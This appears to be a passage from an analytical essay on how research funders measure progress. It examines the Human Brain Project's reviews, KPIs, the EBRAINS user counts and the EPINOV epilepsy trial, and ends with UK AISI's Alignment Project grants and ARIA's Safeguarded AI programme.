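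The reviewers' published summary, dated 3 March, was blunter. They wanted decision-making to be "simple, fair, and transparent", and told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". Grant reports in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* that the reviewers gave the project until June to make the improvements. Alexandre Pouget, a neuroscientist at the University of Geneva and a critic of the project, said the panel was making exactly the same points as the protesters.

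The reviewers left the choice of a new form of governance to the mediators and remained anonymous, according to Medical Xpress' *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (2015). Anonymity can help reviewers to be frank in a field where researchers may later judge one another's grants. But the protesters had asked for an independent review, and without names nobody outside the Commission could check whether the reviewers were independent.

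On 26 February, before the summary was published, the project's board voted to disband the three-person executive committee that had been running the project. The board's 22 members took over the committee's decisions. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) connects the vote with the neuroscientists' complaints. The Commission's experts had met the project's leaders a month before the vote, so the board may have been responding to both the complaints and the experts.

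The mediators reported later in March and endorsed almost every complaint the protesters had made, according to Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain*. They objected that a few leading scientists held too much power, notably Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, who had conceived the project. They also wanted its directors to break the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined parts with concrete, achievable objectives, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

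The board voted that month to restore cognitive neuroscience to the core of the project, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015). In May the project invited proposals for this work, and it selected four projects worth €8 million in total. It also sought help designing a new governance system from a group that included directors of large scientific organisations such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

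### A new goal

The Commission used both panels' findings to renegotiate the project's plans. The scientific aim became an integrated understanding of the brain at several levels, from molecules to behaviour, and the Commission now stated more openly that it was paying for a European research infrastructure. In March 2016 the project's executive director presented this to national funders as a "re-centered aim", with one slide including the words "crisis is over" (Ebell, 2016, in *HBP Status Update for the BoF*). Simulating the brain was now one of six objectives, and the slides gave no date for a complete human model.

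Two panels had put their reasons for this change of goal on record. They had good grounds for asking the project to promise less and to build things other scientists would use. I think few neuroscientists would have wanted the Commission to hold the project to the 2023 model.

The change also had a drawback, because nobody outside the project could now learn anything from whether it met the 2023 date. The new goal was a justified correction, but it also moved the project towards what it could achieve, since a platform is much easier to finish than an explanation of the brain.

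### How the project described its review to national governments

In September 2015 the project prepared slides for the national governments that the Commission hoped would help pay for the flagship. One slide described the Commission's review as a "positive review" that had ranked the project as a good one that had fulfilled many of its first-year goals (Human Brain Project, 2015). The slide did not mention the June deadline or the warning about unrealistic expectations. It reduced the mediation report to recommendations on governance and cognitive neuroscience, and left out the advice to break up the simulation. Probably because of a typing error, it also dated both documents to March 2014, a year too early and four months before the open letter.

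The press had given almost the opposite impression. Grant's article said the project "must reform or die", although its board chairman, Philippe Gillet, had said he did not see the assessment as entirely negative.

Both accounts could be accurate. The Commission's usual review form had four grades of progress, from excellent to unsatisfactory. The second, "good", meant that a project had achieved most of its goals for the period with fairly minor deviations. A project could earn that grade by completing its planned tasks even if the same reviewers thought its management needed an overhaul. Another slide described the open letter and included the claim that the "concentration of power" had been reduced. But the presentation ended with a question about how each country could contribute, and a ministry that relied on the slides would not have known what the reviewers wanted changed.

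### Six platforms launched, three ready for users

On 30 March 2016 the project launched the first versions of all six platforms for outside scientists, as its milestones required. Carrozza and colleagues report that experts reviewed the project again that May and June and judged three of the six mature enough to attract their first users. Readiness for users would have been a better milestone than the launch, which marked only the delivery of the platforms.

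The experts thought some of the work was outstanding, and the project's prototype brain-like chips were reportedly ahead of anything else in the field. But the quality of the research was uneven. The experts wanted stronger connections between some of the subprojects. They also wanted the project to prove the value of its infrastructure to all of its own scientific communities, which should have been the easiest users to win over.

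The public summaries were again brief and favourable. Nanowerk reported that the reviewers praised "significant progress", and *State of Play of FET Flagships*, slides by the Commission official de Touzalin (2016), records a "positive conclusion". The project then received €89 million for April 2016 to March 2018. Approval had "by no means" been certain, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Human Brain Project*, and Ebell told national funders that the project was adjusting its proposal in response to reviewers' comments. He also planned to describe the entire project as a set of interdependent tasks, much as Carrese and Baker had charted the search for a leukaemia virus.

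Reviews could change small pieces of work too. A team at King's College London had planned a report on the philosophical questions that different kinds of brain model raise. After a technical review by the Commission, a workshop and some initiatives within the project, the team decided instead to study how modellers with different approaches could work together, according to its *Foresight Report on Future Neuroscience*.

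### Targets exceeded, indicators criticised

The Commission had also asked six senior experts, led by the Italian engineer Maria Chiara Carrozza, to evaluate the flagship scheme itself. They collected the views of 48 people and read the technical reviews, but did not review the science again. In February 2017 they reported that both flagships had met their KPI targets and exceeded some, such as the number of scientific papers. They also called some KPIs "very traditional" and asked for more sophisticated ones that reflected the purpose of a flagship.

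The evaluators got some of their information from TAIPI (Tools and Actions for Impact Assessment and Policymakers Information), a project that began in early 2015 to assess the effects of both flagships. Its staff developed methods and indicators, and planned to give them to the flagships as "dashboards" for use after TAIPI ended. One indicator of efficiency was the share of the budget spent on management, which TAIPI put at about 4.7% for the ramp-up phase. The evaluators doubted that this was a satisfactory measure, and a badly run project could score well on it by spending too little on management.

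TAIPI may have improved the figures it was supposed to assess. The Commission gave the number of partner projects as an example of a flagship KPI, and the Human Brain Project's 2015 slides list one such project, funded by the Commission to work on impact assessment, that was presumably TAIPI.

The evaluators praised the flagships for beating their targets but criticised the targets themselves, because they were judging both whether the flagships had produced as much as they promised and whether those products were what the scheme was for. Almost any large research project produces papers and doctoral students. The Human Brain Project's reported total of papers, which could only rise, went from 101 after 18 months to about 700 by 2017.

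Reviewers had praised the graphene project's science almost without reservation, while the Human Brain Project had been through a crisis that the evaluators thought had "certainly slowed down" its work. Both flagships still exceeded targets, so a funder couldn't tell from those results that one of them was in trouble.

The evaluators suggested counting papers by authors from several disciplines and licences sold to companies outside the consortium. They also wanted to know how successful the collaborations between disciplines were, and whether the flagships were closing unpromising lines of research to free money for better ones. Tracking these closures seems the most useful suggestion, because managers get no credit for stopping anything under most research indicators. The count of interdisciplinary papers would be easy to inflate, since a team could add a co-author from another department.

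However, the "purpose" in their recommendation was mainly the flagship scheme's, which they described as science-driven innovation for Europe. They wanted to track industry's involvement, economic potential, and progress along the EU's technology readiness scale, which runs from a basic principle to a proven system. Those indicators, like the Commission's original examples of KPIs, suit graphene research better than brain research.

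The evaluators' overall verdict was also more favourable than their evidence supported. They called the flagships good value for money, but wrote that the benefit of funding the work at EU level had "yet to be fully demonstrated". They also said it was too early to judge efficiency in detail, although they had themselves complained about KPIs that the flagships had marked "too early to evaluate".

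In May 2017 the Commission accepted part of the criticism. It promised to improve the running flagships' KPIs, according to *Interim Evaluation of FET Flagships* (de Touzalin, 2017). The Human Brain Project later reported against a new set of 15 KPIs.

### The 2017 review

Fourteen experts reviewed the project again in June 2017, after the first year of its two-year grant. *HBP and Graphene Flagships State of Play* (de Touzalin, 2017), addressed to national funders, reports that they found that the project had passed most of its milestones and its new organisation was working. The experts still wanted it to integrate its activities better and to concentrate on providing the facilities that neuroscience, medicine and computing needed.

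Smaller reviews that July and October examined three subprojects. The mouse brain and virtual robot teams had made good technical progress but needed closer links with theory and simulation. The medical team had to show by the end of the grant that its platform worked at individual sites and could in principle combine data across them. The Commission also wanted the project to reconsider its later medical plans, and the project arranged to invite proposals for new medical work in January 2018. Periodic review is good for this kind of correction, because it let the experts find a specific weakness in time for the next grant.

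The table sets the short public summaries of the three main reviews beside what the experts wanted changed.

| Review | Public summary | What the experts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Positive review" (the project) | Fairer decision-making, closer links between experiments and simulation, realistic promises |
| 2016 | "Positive conclusion" (the Commission) | More even quality, stronger links between subprojects, proof that the infrastructure was useful |
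| 2017 | "Overall good progress" (the Commission) | Better integration, more focus on providing facilities |

All three panels asked for closer integration. The repetition does not prove that the project ignored its reviewers, because it is difficult to get a hundred institutions to work on one problem. After 2015, the project made a real attempt to respond by creating co-design projects that cut across several subprojects. But none of the public summaries gives a measure of integration, so nobody outside the project could tell whether integration was improving.

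### What the protest changed

The reforms of 2015 went much further than the changes that followed the later reviews. Within nine months of the open letter, the project had disbanded its executive committee and restored cognitive neuroscience, and the Commission then renegotiated the project's aims. The first review favoured similar changes, but its experts met six months after the letter, when the dispute was widely known in the field, so nobody can tell what they would have written without it.

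There are reasons to think the reviewers would have been less critical. A panel of 25 experts had chosen the project in late 2012, when its leaders were already promising a model of the human brain. The timetable also worked against the reviewers, because the board had decided to cut cognitive neuroscience before the reviewers first met. The protesters could also apply pressure that reviewers cannot, because the project was building tools for neuroscientists and a boycott by hundreds of them would have removed many of its future users.

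Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) put much of the blame on the funders in Brussels, for poor oversight and for putting politics ahead of science. The European Commission defended its role in a list of lessons published in October 2016, in which Thomas Skordas, the acting director responsible, credited "an open and trusted collaboration" with the flagships for identifying challenges and finding solutions. The same document says a flagship must separate scientific, financial and day-to-day decisions "from the outset", which comes close to admitting that the Human Brain Project should have done so in 2013. Skordas signed it together with the directors of both flagships, so it is not an independent account.

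A better defence is that the protest could not have changed the project without the Commission's procedure. The letter had no legal force, and the mediators could only make recommendations. The Commission was able to write these into the plan for the next grant because that grant did not yet exist. If the Commission had committed ten years of funding in 2013, the project's leaders could have waited for the anger to pass.

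The reviews changed what the project did with its money, but had no visible effect on how much the Commission planned to give it. The project's slides from September 2015 list planned grants of €89 million, €88 million and €150 million. At the end of 2017, after two more reviews, de Touzalin gave the same figures. The graphene flagship was due to receive identical sums, despite its much smoother start.

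The last of those grants was to run for three years, from April 2020 to March 2023. The interim evaluators had asked for longer grants because the consortia were constantly writing proposals, and the Commission agreed. The longer grant would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also leave the Commission with no later flagship grant to withhold if the final reviews went badly.

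## EBRAINS and the counting of users, 2018 to 2026

The Human Brain Project's last flagship grant began in April 2020. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the first of the grant's seven objectives was to establish EBRAINS, a research infrastructure that gives scientists online access to brain atlases, datasets, simulation software and supercomputers. Six research institutions had set up a non-profit association to run it in August 2019. According to EBRAINS's annual report for 2021–22, the association also became coordinator of the whole project in March 2021. From then on, it was responsible both for reporting the project's progress to the Commission and for finding money for EBRAINS after the project ended.

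### From a model of the brain to tools for studying it

The Human Brain Project's stated aim shifted from emulating the brain's capabilities to building an infrastructure that would help other people understand the brain. The original grant proposal promised an infrastructure as a means to a larger aim, which Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) quote in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* as "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The Commission's 2014 paper on the flagships gave 2023 as the date for a model of the human brain. *Updating the HBP Outcomes* (Human Brain Project, January 2021) gave the vision as a deeper understanding of the brain "by building a European infrastructure". Three years later, Pipa and colleagues described the project's specific objective as "developing a federated ICT infrastructure", meaning computing services that several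 centres run jointly, to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data.

One can read this as drift towards what the consortium could deliver, which fits Frégnac's complaint about its shifting objectives. The last work plan, summarised in RWTH Aachen's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 3*, made the infrastructure the flagship's successor, so that the project would end by handing over a product.

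The Human Brain Project says that it did what it set out to do. Its 2023 brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, quotes a 2012 summary of the goal, which was to "lay the technical foundations for a new model" of brain research based on computing, and declares that the project "has delivered". The quotation is genuine, and it weakens the charge that the infrastructure was an afterthought. But when a project has many early documents, one of them usually contains a sentence that describes what the project ended up doing, and the brochure's summary does not include the 2023 model.

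A better defence is that the change was a justified correction that the mediators and the Commission's reviewers had asked for. The project's subsequent measures of itself are harder to defend, because they mostly covered the infrastructure, which is only worth building for the research that people do with it.

Pipa and colleagues write that linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour is "still in its early phase". Simulating large models cell by cell takes more computing power than most researchers can get. The project's whole-brain simulations mostly use population models, which treat many nerve cells as a single unit. Whether these count as the model of the human brain promised for 2023 still depends on how that model is defined.

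### Demonstrations, services and hospitals

The project chose a set of demonstrations, called Showcases, for the first checkpoint of its last grant. Amunts and Swieboda (2020), two of its leaders, told national funders that these would show progress after nine months. One was an early prototype of software connected to the brain atlases, and another was a proof-of-concept simulation of the whole brain in different states. The Commission's experts examined the Showcases in early 2021, and EBRAINS quoted their finding that these "start to demonstrate critical elements" of the project and its infrastructure.

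Demonstrations are reasonable milestones for a programme whose reviewers keep asking for closer integration, because a Showcase fails if its parts don't work together. But the project's own scientists built these Showcases with the tools' developers available to help, so they provide little evidence about whether a laboratory in another country could do the same from the documentation.

The project also counted what it had made available. Partway through the last grant, CORDIS reported that the EBRAINS portal had grown from six services at the start of the grant to 25. The Medical Informatics Platform, which lets researchers analyse patient records without moving them out of the hospital, was installed in 30 hospitals in the previous phase and 60 by the end.

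Counting the hospitals that run a platform can mislead. The Medical Informatics Platform was running in 60 hospitals, but Pipa and colleagues found that its use had "remained limited". Newer platforms, which had started small and served particular projects, seemed to them to work better. One of these, for recordings from electrodes inside the brain, was in use at ten hospitals, so a KPI that counted installations would have ranked it below the Medical Informatics Platform.

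In 2022 the Commission's experts spent four days reviewing a 250-page report on the first 21 months of the grant. EBRAINS published some of their preliminary feedback, which said the project had "achieved most of its objectives and milestones" with relatively minor deviations. This is close to the Commission's standard wording for a grade of "good". The experts also wrote that the project had "delivered exceptional results with potentially significant impact", which the chief executive quoted in his opening letter to the annual report. A later page of the report includes more of the sentence, "(even if not all objectives", but cuts it off before the bracket closes.

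EBRAINS (2023) reports that, in response to the review, the project significantly amended its grant to realign activities and resources.

EBRAINS's managers also set strategic objectives, each with "key results" to reach by the end of 2023, and reported on them every quarter. In November 2022 the board agreed to cut the number of key results and reword some of the targets. By the end of March 2023, EBRAINS had achieved 11 of the remaining 27 key results and 3 of its 15 objectives. Few organisations publish such figures about themselves, and EBRAINS deserves some credit for doing so. But the annual report does not list the key results that the board dropped, so readers cannot tell whether they had become pointless or EBRAINS was about to miss them.

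In the 2021–22 report, one objective was to "support" the association's members and its national nodes, the groups of institutions that provide EBRAINS services in each country. A year later it had been reworded to "increase number" of both. Members are easier to count than support is to measure, so this looks like a small case of drift. The association had 57 members in June 2023 and 41 by February 2026, according to EBRAINS's *EOSC Federation Build-Up Phase Project Charter* (2026). Members pay a fee, and the flagship's funding had ended, so some institutions may have decided that membership was no longer worth the money. If so, the fall is better evidence than the earlier rise of how much institutions valued membership.

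### The ten-year assessment

The European Commission appointed five outside experts, led by the German neuroinformatics researcher Gordon Pipa, to judge the whole Human Brain Project. They finished in July 2024, and the Commission published their report that September in *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024).

Pipa and colleagues report that the project had 15 KPIs and exceeded the target on nine. The best results were for the number of institutions using EBRAINS, in Europe and worldwide, and the number contributing data and models to it. These are better indicators than the counts of papers and doctoral students that evaluators had called "very traditional" in 2017, because they at least concern whether anyone wants the product. But Pipa and colleagues do not list the 15 indicators or their targets, so a reader cannot tell whether the nine targets were demanding. They also do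 not explain what happened with the other six. The count of nine covers only indicators above 100% of target, so some of the six may have met their targets exactly, while others may have missed badly.

The assessment's totals for papers, patents and companies look different when one goes through the details.

| Reported total | Details |
|---|---|
| 3,137 publications | 2,252 were journal articles. Output per year fell from about 420 in 2018–20 to about 345 in 2020–23 |
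| 92 patent applications | 12 granted, covering nine inventions, and about 35 awaiting a decision |
| 12 start-ups | 11 in Europe and one in the United States |
| 35 results that companies might exploit | 7 had clear potential to become sustainable businesses |

The fall in publications is easy to miss because the brochure's chart shows totals for each phase. The last phase has the tallest bar, with 1,209 publications, but it lasted three and a half years, compared with two for the phase before it. The fall isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the pandemic delayed some experiments and a project building an infrastructure should perhaps write fewer papers.

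Even the cost is uncertain. Pipa and colleagues put it at €607 million of EU funding. The brochure gives the same figure but says it includes the partners' own contributions, and the 2026 charter puts the EU funding at about €1 billion. Anyone calculating what the EU paid per paper or per user would first have to establish which account is right.

The experts also calculated that the start-ups had increased the number of European neurotechnology companies by 4.8%. They divided the 12 start-ups by the 249 neurotechnology companies in the project's partner countries. But one of the 12, Intrinsic Powers, is based in the United States, and without it the figure is 4.4%.

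Several of the others may not count as neurotechnology companies. Qbeast makes a data storage engine, and the experts' own table lists it and Nanomatch as "key user only". Orbit works on responsible research and innovation. Leaving out those three as well gives eight companies, or 3.2%. The calculation also ignores companies that closed during the decade, and it assumes that none of the 12 would have existed without the project. Yet Onward Medical, which makes implants that stimulate the spinal cord, drew only "in part" on research that the project had supported. The start-ups may still be important, and if Onward's implants help paralysed people to walk, that would matter far more than any growth rate. But the 4.8% figure suggests more precision than a list of 12 companies can support.

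The experts were more critical in the chapters on particular fields than in their summary. They found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with few of its results built into EBRAINS. In robotics, the project had only partly connected its platform with its brain models, and it was still unclear how the robotics work related to EBRAINS. These findings are significant because every main review since 2015 had asked for better integration.

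The assessment also leaves some doubt about how integrated EBRAINS itself was. Pipa and colleagues describe about 160 integrated tools, but CORDIS reports that the project developed more than 160 tools and integrated the 65 main ones.

### Reviewers who knew the project well

All five experts had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, some throughout its life. They describe themselves as external and independent, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* uses "independent" in its headline.

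Their experience was valuable because a newcomer reading ten years of reports would have trouble working out which promises had been quietly dropped. Frégnac had complained that the Commission kept replacing its reviewers, but this panel could remember at least part of what earlier panels had asked for. The criticisms of the robotics and AI work also suggest that the experts were willing to be blunt about areas they knew.

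But the experts were partly judging the results of their own advice. An expert who had recommended in 2018, for example, that the project concentrate on its infrastructure would find it awkward to conclude in 2024 that this had been a mistake. The experts write that the consortium "responded in full" to the mediators, who had wanted fewer priorities, but this is hard to reconcile with their own findings on the AI work. The three interviewees they name were all leading members of the project. They mention no interviews with critics, or with scientists who had tried EBRAINS and given up on it.

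Reviewers' familiarity with the project probably did the most harm in the choice of what to judge it against. The Commission asked for an assessment against the project's own objectives and the general aims of the flagship scheme. Reviewers who had watched the objectives change, and had approved the changes, would naturally judge the project against the latest version. A funder could still draw on their experience by having two or three of them brief a new panel, which would then write the conclusions.

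The assessment also came too late to affect the next funding decision. In 2022 EBRAINS was already preparing a bid for €38 million to run the infrastructure after the flagship. The Commission awarded that sum to EBRAINS 2.0, which started in January 2024, six months before the experts finished their assessment. The experts describe the new grant as following from the flagship's success, but the Commission must have judged that success without their report.

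### Who counts as a user

The project's best-known figure for EBRAINS was 8,475 "returning users" from 1,491 institutions in September 2023. Pipa and colleagues repeat it in their summary, but in their chapter on EBRAINS they call the same 8,475 people "users". Later, when they consider the platform's commercial value, they warn that the project's figures "do not stratify one-time login users". Either this warning was unnecessary or the count included people who had logged in only once and were wrongly described as "returning".

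The label for EBRAINS users changed as the reported number grew. Pipa and colleagues mention more than 10,000 users after the project ended, and IEEE EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible* gives "around 10,000 subscribers". The 2026 charter gives 16,000 "Registered Users" on one page and "16K active users" on the next. A registered user has opened an account, while an active user has used the service recently, so the two numbers could be the same only if almost everyone who signed up still used it.

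The count of institutions is better evidence that EBRAINS reached people outside the project. The Human Brain Project had 155 core partners and 33 associated organisations. Even if all of them were among the 1,491 institutions counted, about 1,300 others had at least one user. That is a wide reach for a young platform, but many of these institutions may have had few users, since one student opening an account for a course adds a university to the count. Some of the accounts probably came from the project's education programme, which had 5,500 participants.

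The limited evidence about serious use suggests that it came mostly from people within the project. In 2022 EBRAINS asked a task force to study how scientists worked with the infrastructure. The task force analysed 41 detailed examples from 24 users, 90% of whom were members of the project. The sample was not random, and people close to the project were the most likely to submit examples. But the chairman of EBRAINS also wrote in the 2021–22 annual report that scientific progress so far had come mainly from researchers within the project, with a growing number from outside.

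Between September 2023 and February 2026, the reported number of users rose by almost 90%, while the number of datasets rose by about 10%, from 1,029 to 1,128. People may be using existing data more, which would be a good result, or many of the new accounts may belong to people who visited once and did not return.

Pipa and colleagues argue that even a lower number of outside users would be high for such a new platform. That could be true, but they give neither the number nor another platform to compare it with. A funder would judge 500 outside users very differently from 5,000.

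### A constructed example

Suppose an infrastructure reports 10,000 users, and a reviewer checks the accounts. Of these users, 4,000 logged in only once, and another 2,500 came back but belong to the project that built the infrastructure. The remaining 3,500 are outsiders who returned. The reviewer searches the literature, asks authors a few questions, and finds that 350 of these outsiders published a result that needed the service.

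| Who is counted | People | Share of accounts | What the figure is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an account | 10,000 | 100% | Judging publicity |
| People who came back | 6,000 | 60% | Planning support and computing capacity |
| Outsiders who came back | 3,500 | 35% | Judging demand |
| Outsiders who published a result that needed it | 350 | 3.5% | Judging the contribution to science |

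All four figures are true, and 350 results isn't necessarily disappointing. If 30 of them changed how people study epilepsy, the infrastructure might be well worth its cost. The problem arises when a funder ties funding to the number of users. Without cheating, the managers could run introductory courses, possibly good ones, for 5,000 students who each log in once. The number of users would rise by half, while the other three figures stayed the same.

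Project members are hard to classify as users. While a project is running, they may use its tools because their grants require it, so their use is weak evidence of the tools' quality. Once the grants end, they are free to stop. The end of the Human Brain Project in September 2023 therefore gave EBRAINS an unusually good chance to find out how many former members kept using it without being paid to, but the 2026 charter gives only the total number of users.

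The last row is the most useful and the hardest to measure, because somebody has to decide whether a result "needed" the service. Scientists often thank an infrastructure in a paper when they could have done the same work with other software. Investigating every paper would be too expensive, but a funder could pick 50 at random each year and ask their authors, and one independent specialist, what the authors would have done without the service. The answers would be rough, but still closer to what the funder is paying for than an exact count of accounts.

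### Measures that cost the user something

The supercomputing side of EBRAINS kept a stricter record of use. A related project, ICEI, paid for computing and storage at several European centres, and scientists had to submit a proposal and pass peer review to use them. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* lists 208 proposals and 186 projects granted.

An approved proposal is much better evidence than a login, because somebody had to spend time writing it and persuade a reviewer. The number of approved proposals is also harder to inflate, although the review is not very selective, since nearly nine in ten are accepted. According to the project's brochure, only a handful of neuroscience projects had supercomputer allocations when the flagship began, and more than a hundred had since received them through this scheme. It is plausible that this reflects a change in how the field works. However,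 the brochure's breakdown puts computational neuroscience and the Human Brain Project in a single category, so here too one can't separate project members from other users.

Other infrastructures have been clearer about what such figures can show. EIRENE's *Evaluation methodology & preliminary set of KPIs*, written for a new European infrastructure that studies people's exposure to their environment, defines KPIs as measures of "performance, not impact". It also says that its first indicators are provisional, because the objectives are still too general to settle how the indicators should be calculated. This is a sensible order, since a figure like "active users" means very little until someone has defined an active user.

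EBRAINS could now get better figures from its Open Metrics Framework, which it launched during EBRAINS 2.0 to monitor the use and availability of each service. It wants to offer the framework to other members of the European Open Science Cloud, a network of data services for researchers. Its plan includes an "impact assessment" based on uptime, adoption and utilisation. By EIRENE's definition all three measure performance, and a service could do well on them without helping anyone learn anything new about the brain.

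### EBRAINS 2.0 and the epilepsy trial

In 2022 the Human Brain Project's grant supplied 81% of the EBRAINS association's income. National governments were meant to pay most of the running costs later, which would be a useful test, since a ministry has little reason to support a service its own scientists don't use. ESFRI, the forum through which European countries plan their research infrastructures, accepted EBRAINS on to its roadmap in 2021 as a probationary "project" and rated the proposal "high", the third of four grades. Under ESFRI's rules, a project becomes a "landmark" once it is operating with national funding. EBRAINS described itself as a landmark in February 2026, but much of its work still depended on the Commission's €38 million, which runs until the end of that year.

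Pipa and colleagues had advised EBRAINS 2.0 to concentrate on making its tools easier to use and able to serve more people. The first official report, CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, covers January 2024 to June 2025 and suggests that the project was following some of this advice. The project was testing new tools for usability, had written a handbook with more than 100 guides, and was building a standard software package so that the tools install and run the same way everywhere. It had also added data to its atlases, catalogued 12 ready-to-run brain models, and started collecting brain scans to a common standard at several European sites.

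Nearly all of these are outputs. The report says that one new analysis tool increased the user community, but it doesn't give the number of users or mention any discovery an outside group made with EBRAINS. This may be reasonable after 18 months, but it means the Commission would have had to decide what to do after 2026 on much the same kind of evidence as before.

The project did have one chance of direct evidence about patients. When medication doesn't stop a person's epileptic seizures, surgeons can sometimes help by removing the brain tissue where the seizures start, but that tissue is hard to find. Researchers in the project built a computer model of each patient's brain from scans and recordings, and used it to estimate where the seizures began. EPINOV, a randomised trial at 13 French hospitals with an expected 356 patients, is testing whether surgeons get better results when they have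 the model.

Whether a patient goes on having seizures is much closer to an outcome than anything else the project counted. In July 2024 Pipa and colleagues expected the results of the EPINOV trial within months, yet in the same passage they described the method as "validated through the EPINOV trial", before anyone could have known whether it was. The EBRAINS 2.0 report, which runs to June 2025, lists a virtual brain for mapping seizures among its demonstrations but gives no trial result.

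By the project's other measures, the epilepsy work had already succeeded. It had produced well-cited papers, a start-up company and four of the 12 patents. These would stay in the totals even if the trial found that the model made no difference to patients.

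## How alignment funders and AI laboratories measure progress, 2023 to 2026

AI alignment is the research problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Like the campaign against cancer, it has no agreed test of completion, even though OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The problem also changes faster than those in the earlier programmes. Leukaemia was much the same disease in 1985 as in 1965, but AI companies release new models every few months, and a method that works on this year's model may fail on the next.

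### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened a fund called the Alignment Project with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Researchers could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 of the applications and funded 60. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

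UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for a first application: relevance, feasibility, novelty, "actionable" results, and a team likely to deliver. An AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, then spent four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant write a full proposal. The sponsor could not sit on the panel that judged it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this rule guards against "advocacy bias". For a long time, the NCI's virus programme did not separate these two roles.

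The institute pays projects monthly for work already done, once it receives a report against milestones. Monitoring typically includes a monthly call with the sponsor and some agreed metrics. At the end, AISI staff read a final report and decide whether the project has met "all agreed outcomes". If a team can't finish, the funders hold a formal review and may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the team has valid reasons.

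This is much closer supervision than an NCI grantee gets, and it should catch a project that has stalled. But the deliverables the institute accepts (papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes) are all outputs. The arrangement also suits software better than theory. A mathematician who agrees to prove that a training method is safe, but finds a counterexample instead, has missed the agreed outcome and yet may have done more for alignment than a proof would have. The institute might well accept that as a valid reason, but a cautious applicant would still do better to promise a paper on the subject than a proof.

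One of the 60 projects shows how the difficulty grows as the work gets closer to the goal. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to know whether a new optimiser gives more predictable results at a meaningful scale, and whether they can use that predictability to steer training towards aligned solutions. They can probably answer the first question within one grant. To answer the second, they would need a reliable way to tell an aligned model from one that only looks aligned, which the field doesn't have.

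When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project grants, it said applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August 2026, *The Alignment Project* website described a similar programme that year as "unlikely". It summarised the first round by the money awarded and the number of projects, which is reasonable because most of the work had been under way for only a few months. In the same year, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation. The website gives no reason for the change, so the two events may be unconnected. But if any project sponsors leave, their projects will lose the reviewers who know what the original proposals were for.

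### Safeguarded AI and the £18 million it did not award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of risky research. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme started in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to replace tests of AI systems with mathematical guarantees.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" for deciding whether to deploy a system. AI models would first help experts write a mathematical model of the system's operating environment, such as a power grid, and a precise definition of harm. A second set of AI models would search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below a fixed limit (1 in 10,000 in one example) under every starting condition the experts consider plausible. A simple program that people can inspect would then check the proof, and the operator would deploy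 the system only if the proof passed.

This gives alignment a test with a yes or no answer, which it otherwise lacks. But the answer is only as reliable as the mathematical model. If the experts leave out a way for the grid to fail, the grid can still fail that way even though the proof passes.

Dalrymple planned to judge each part of the programme differently. The table sets his tests beside what had happened by mid-2026.

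| Part of the programme | Planned test of success | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How far researchers built on one another's work, plus subjective review | Continued with a wider scope |
| Core software | Whether it met requirements drawn up with the theorists | Continued with a wider scope |
| Tools for human users | Reviews by users across the programme | Continued with a wider scope |
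| Machine learning | Benchmarks built by the applications teams | ARIA cancelled the £18 million award |
| Applications | An organisation running a real system in practice | ARIA dropped the second phase for physical systems and moved to cybersecurity |

Most of these tests measure whether other people can use the work, and people outside the team make that judgement. A weakness of the test for theory is that a small group of mathematicians can build on each other's results for years without helping anyone else.

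For the machine learning part of its programme, ARIA first paid up to five teams to develop proposals over three and a half months. It then planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for technical milestones, quarterly reports and at least £3.6 million from other funders. It also set dated milestones for the rest of the programme, such as a full specification of the mathematical language by September 2026 and working products or pilots by the end of 2027.

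One question in that call is worth copying. It required applicants to propose a number to track for each technical objective, measure what existing tools could already achieve, and predict how the number would change over two years, accounting for both general improvements in AI and the team's own work. A funder can use those figures to subtract the progress expected without its grant.

ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025, before it could use the answers to judge a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supported this. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was supposed to develop, and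 that ARIA would probably select nobody. When he mentioned this to two colleagues, one asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed to do so in a single call.

The European Commission reviewed the Human Brain Project for years without any visible effect on its planned budget. ARIA redirected almost a third of a programme's money after a few conversations, because a manager with authority over several teams had noticed that a central assumption was wrong. The speed also had drawbacks, since applicants had already put work into proposals of up to 50 pages and no outside panel tested Dalrymple's forecast before ARIA acted on it.

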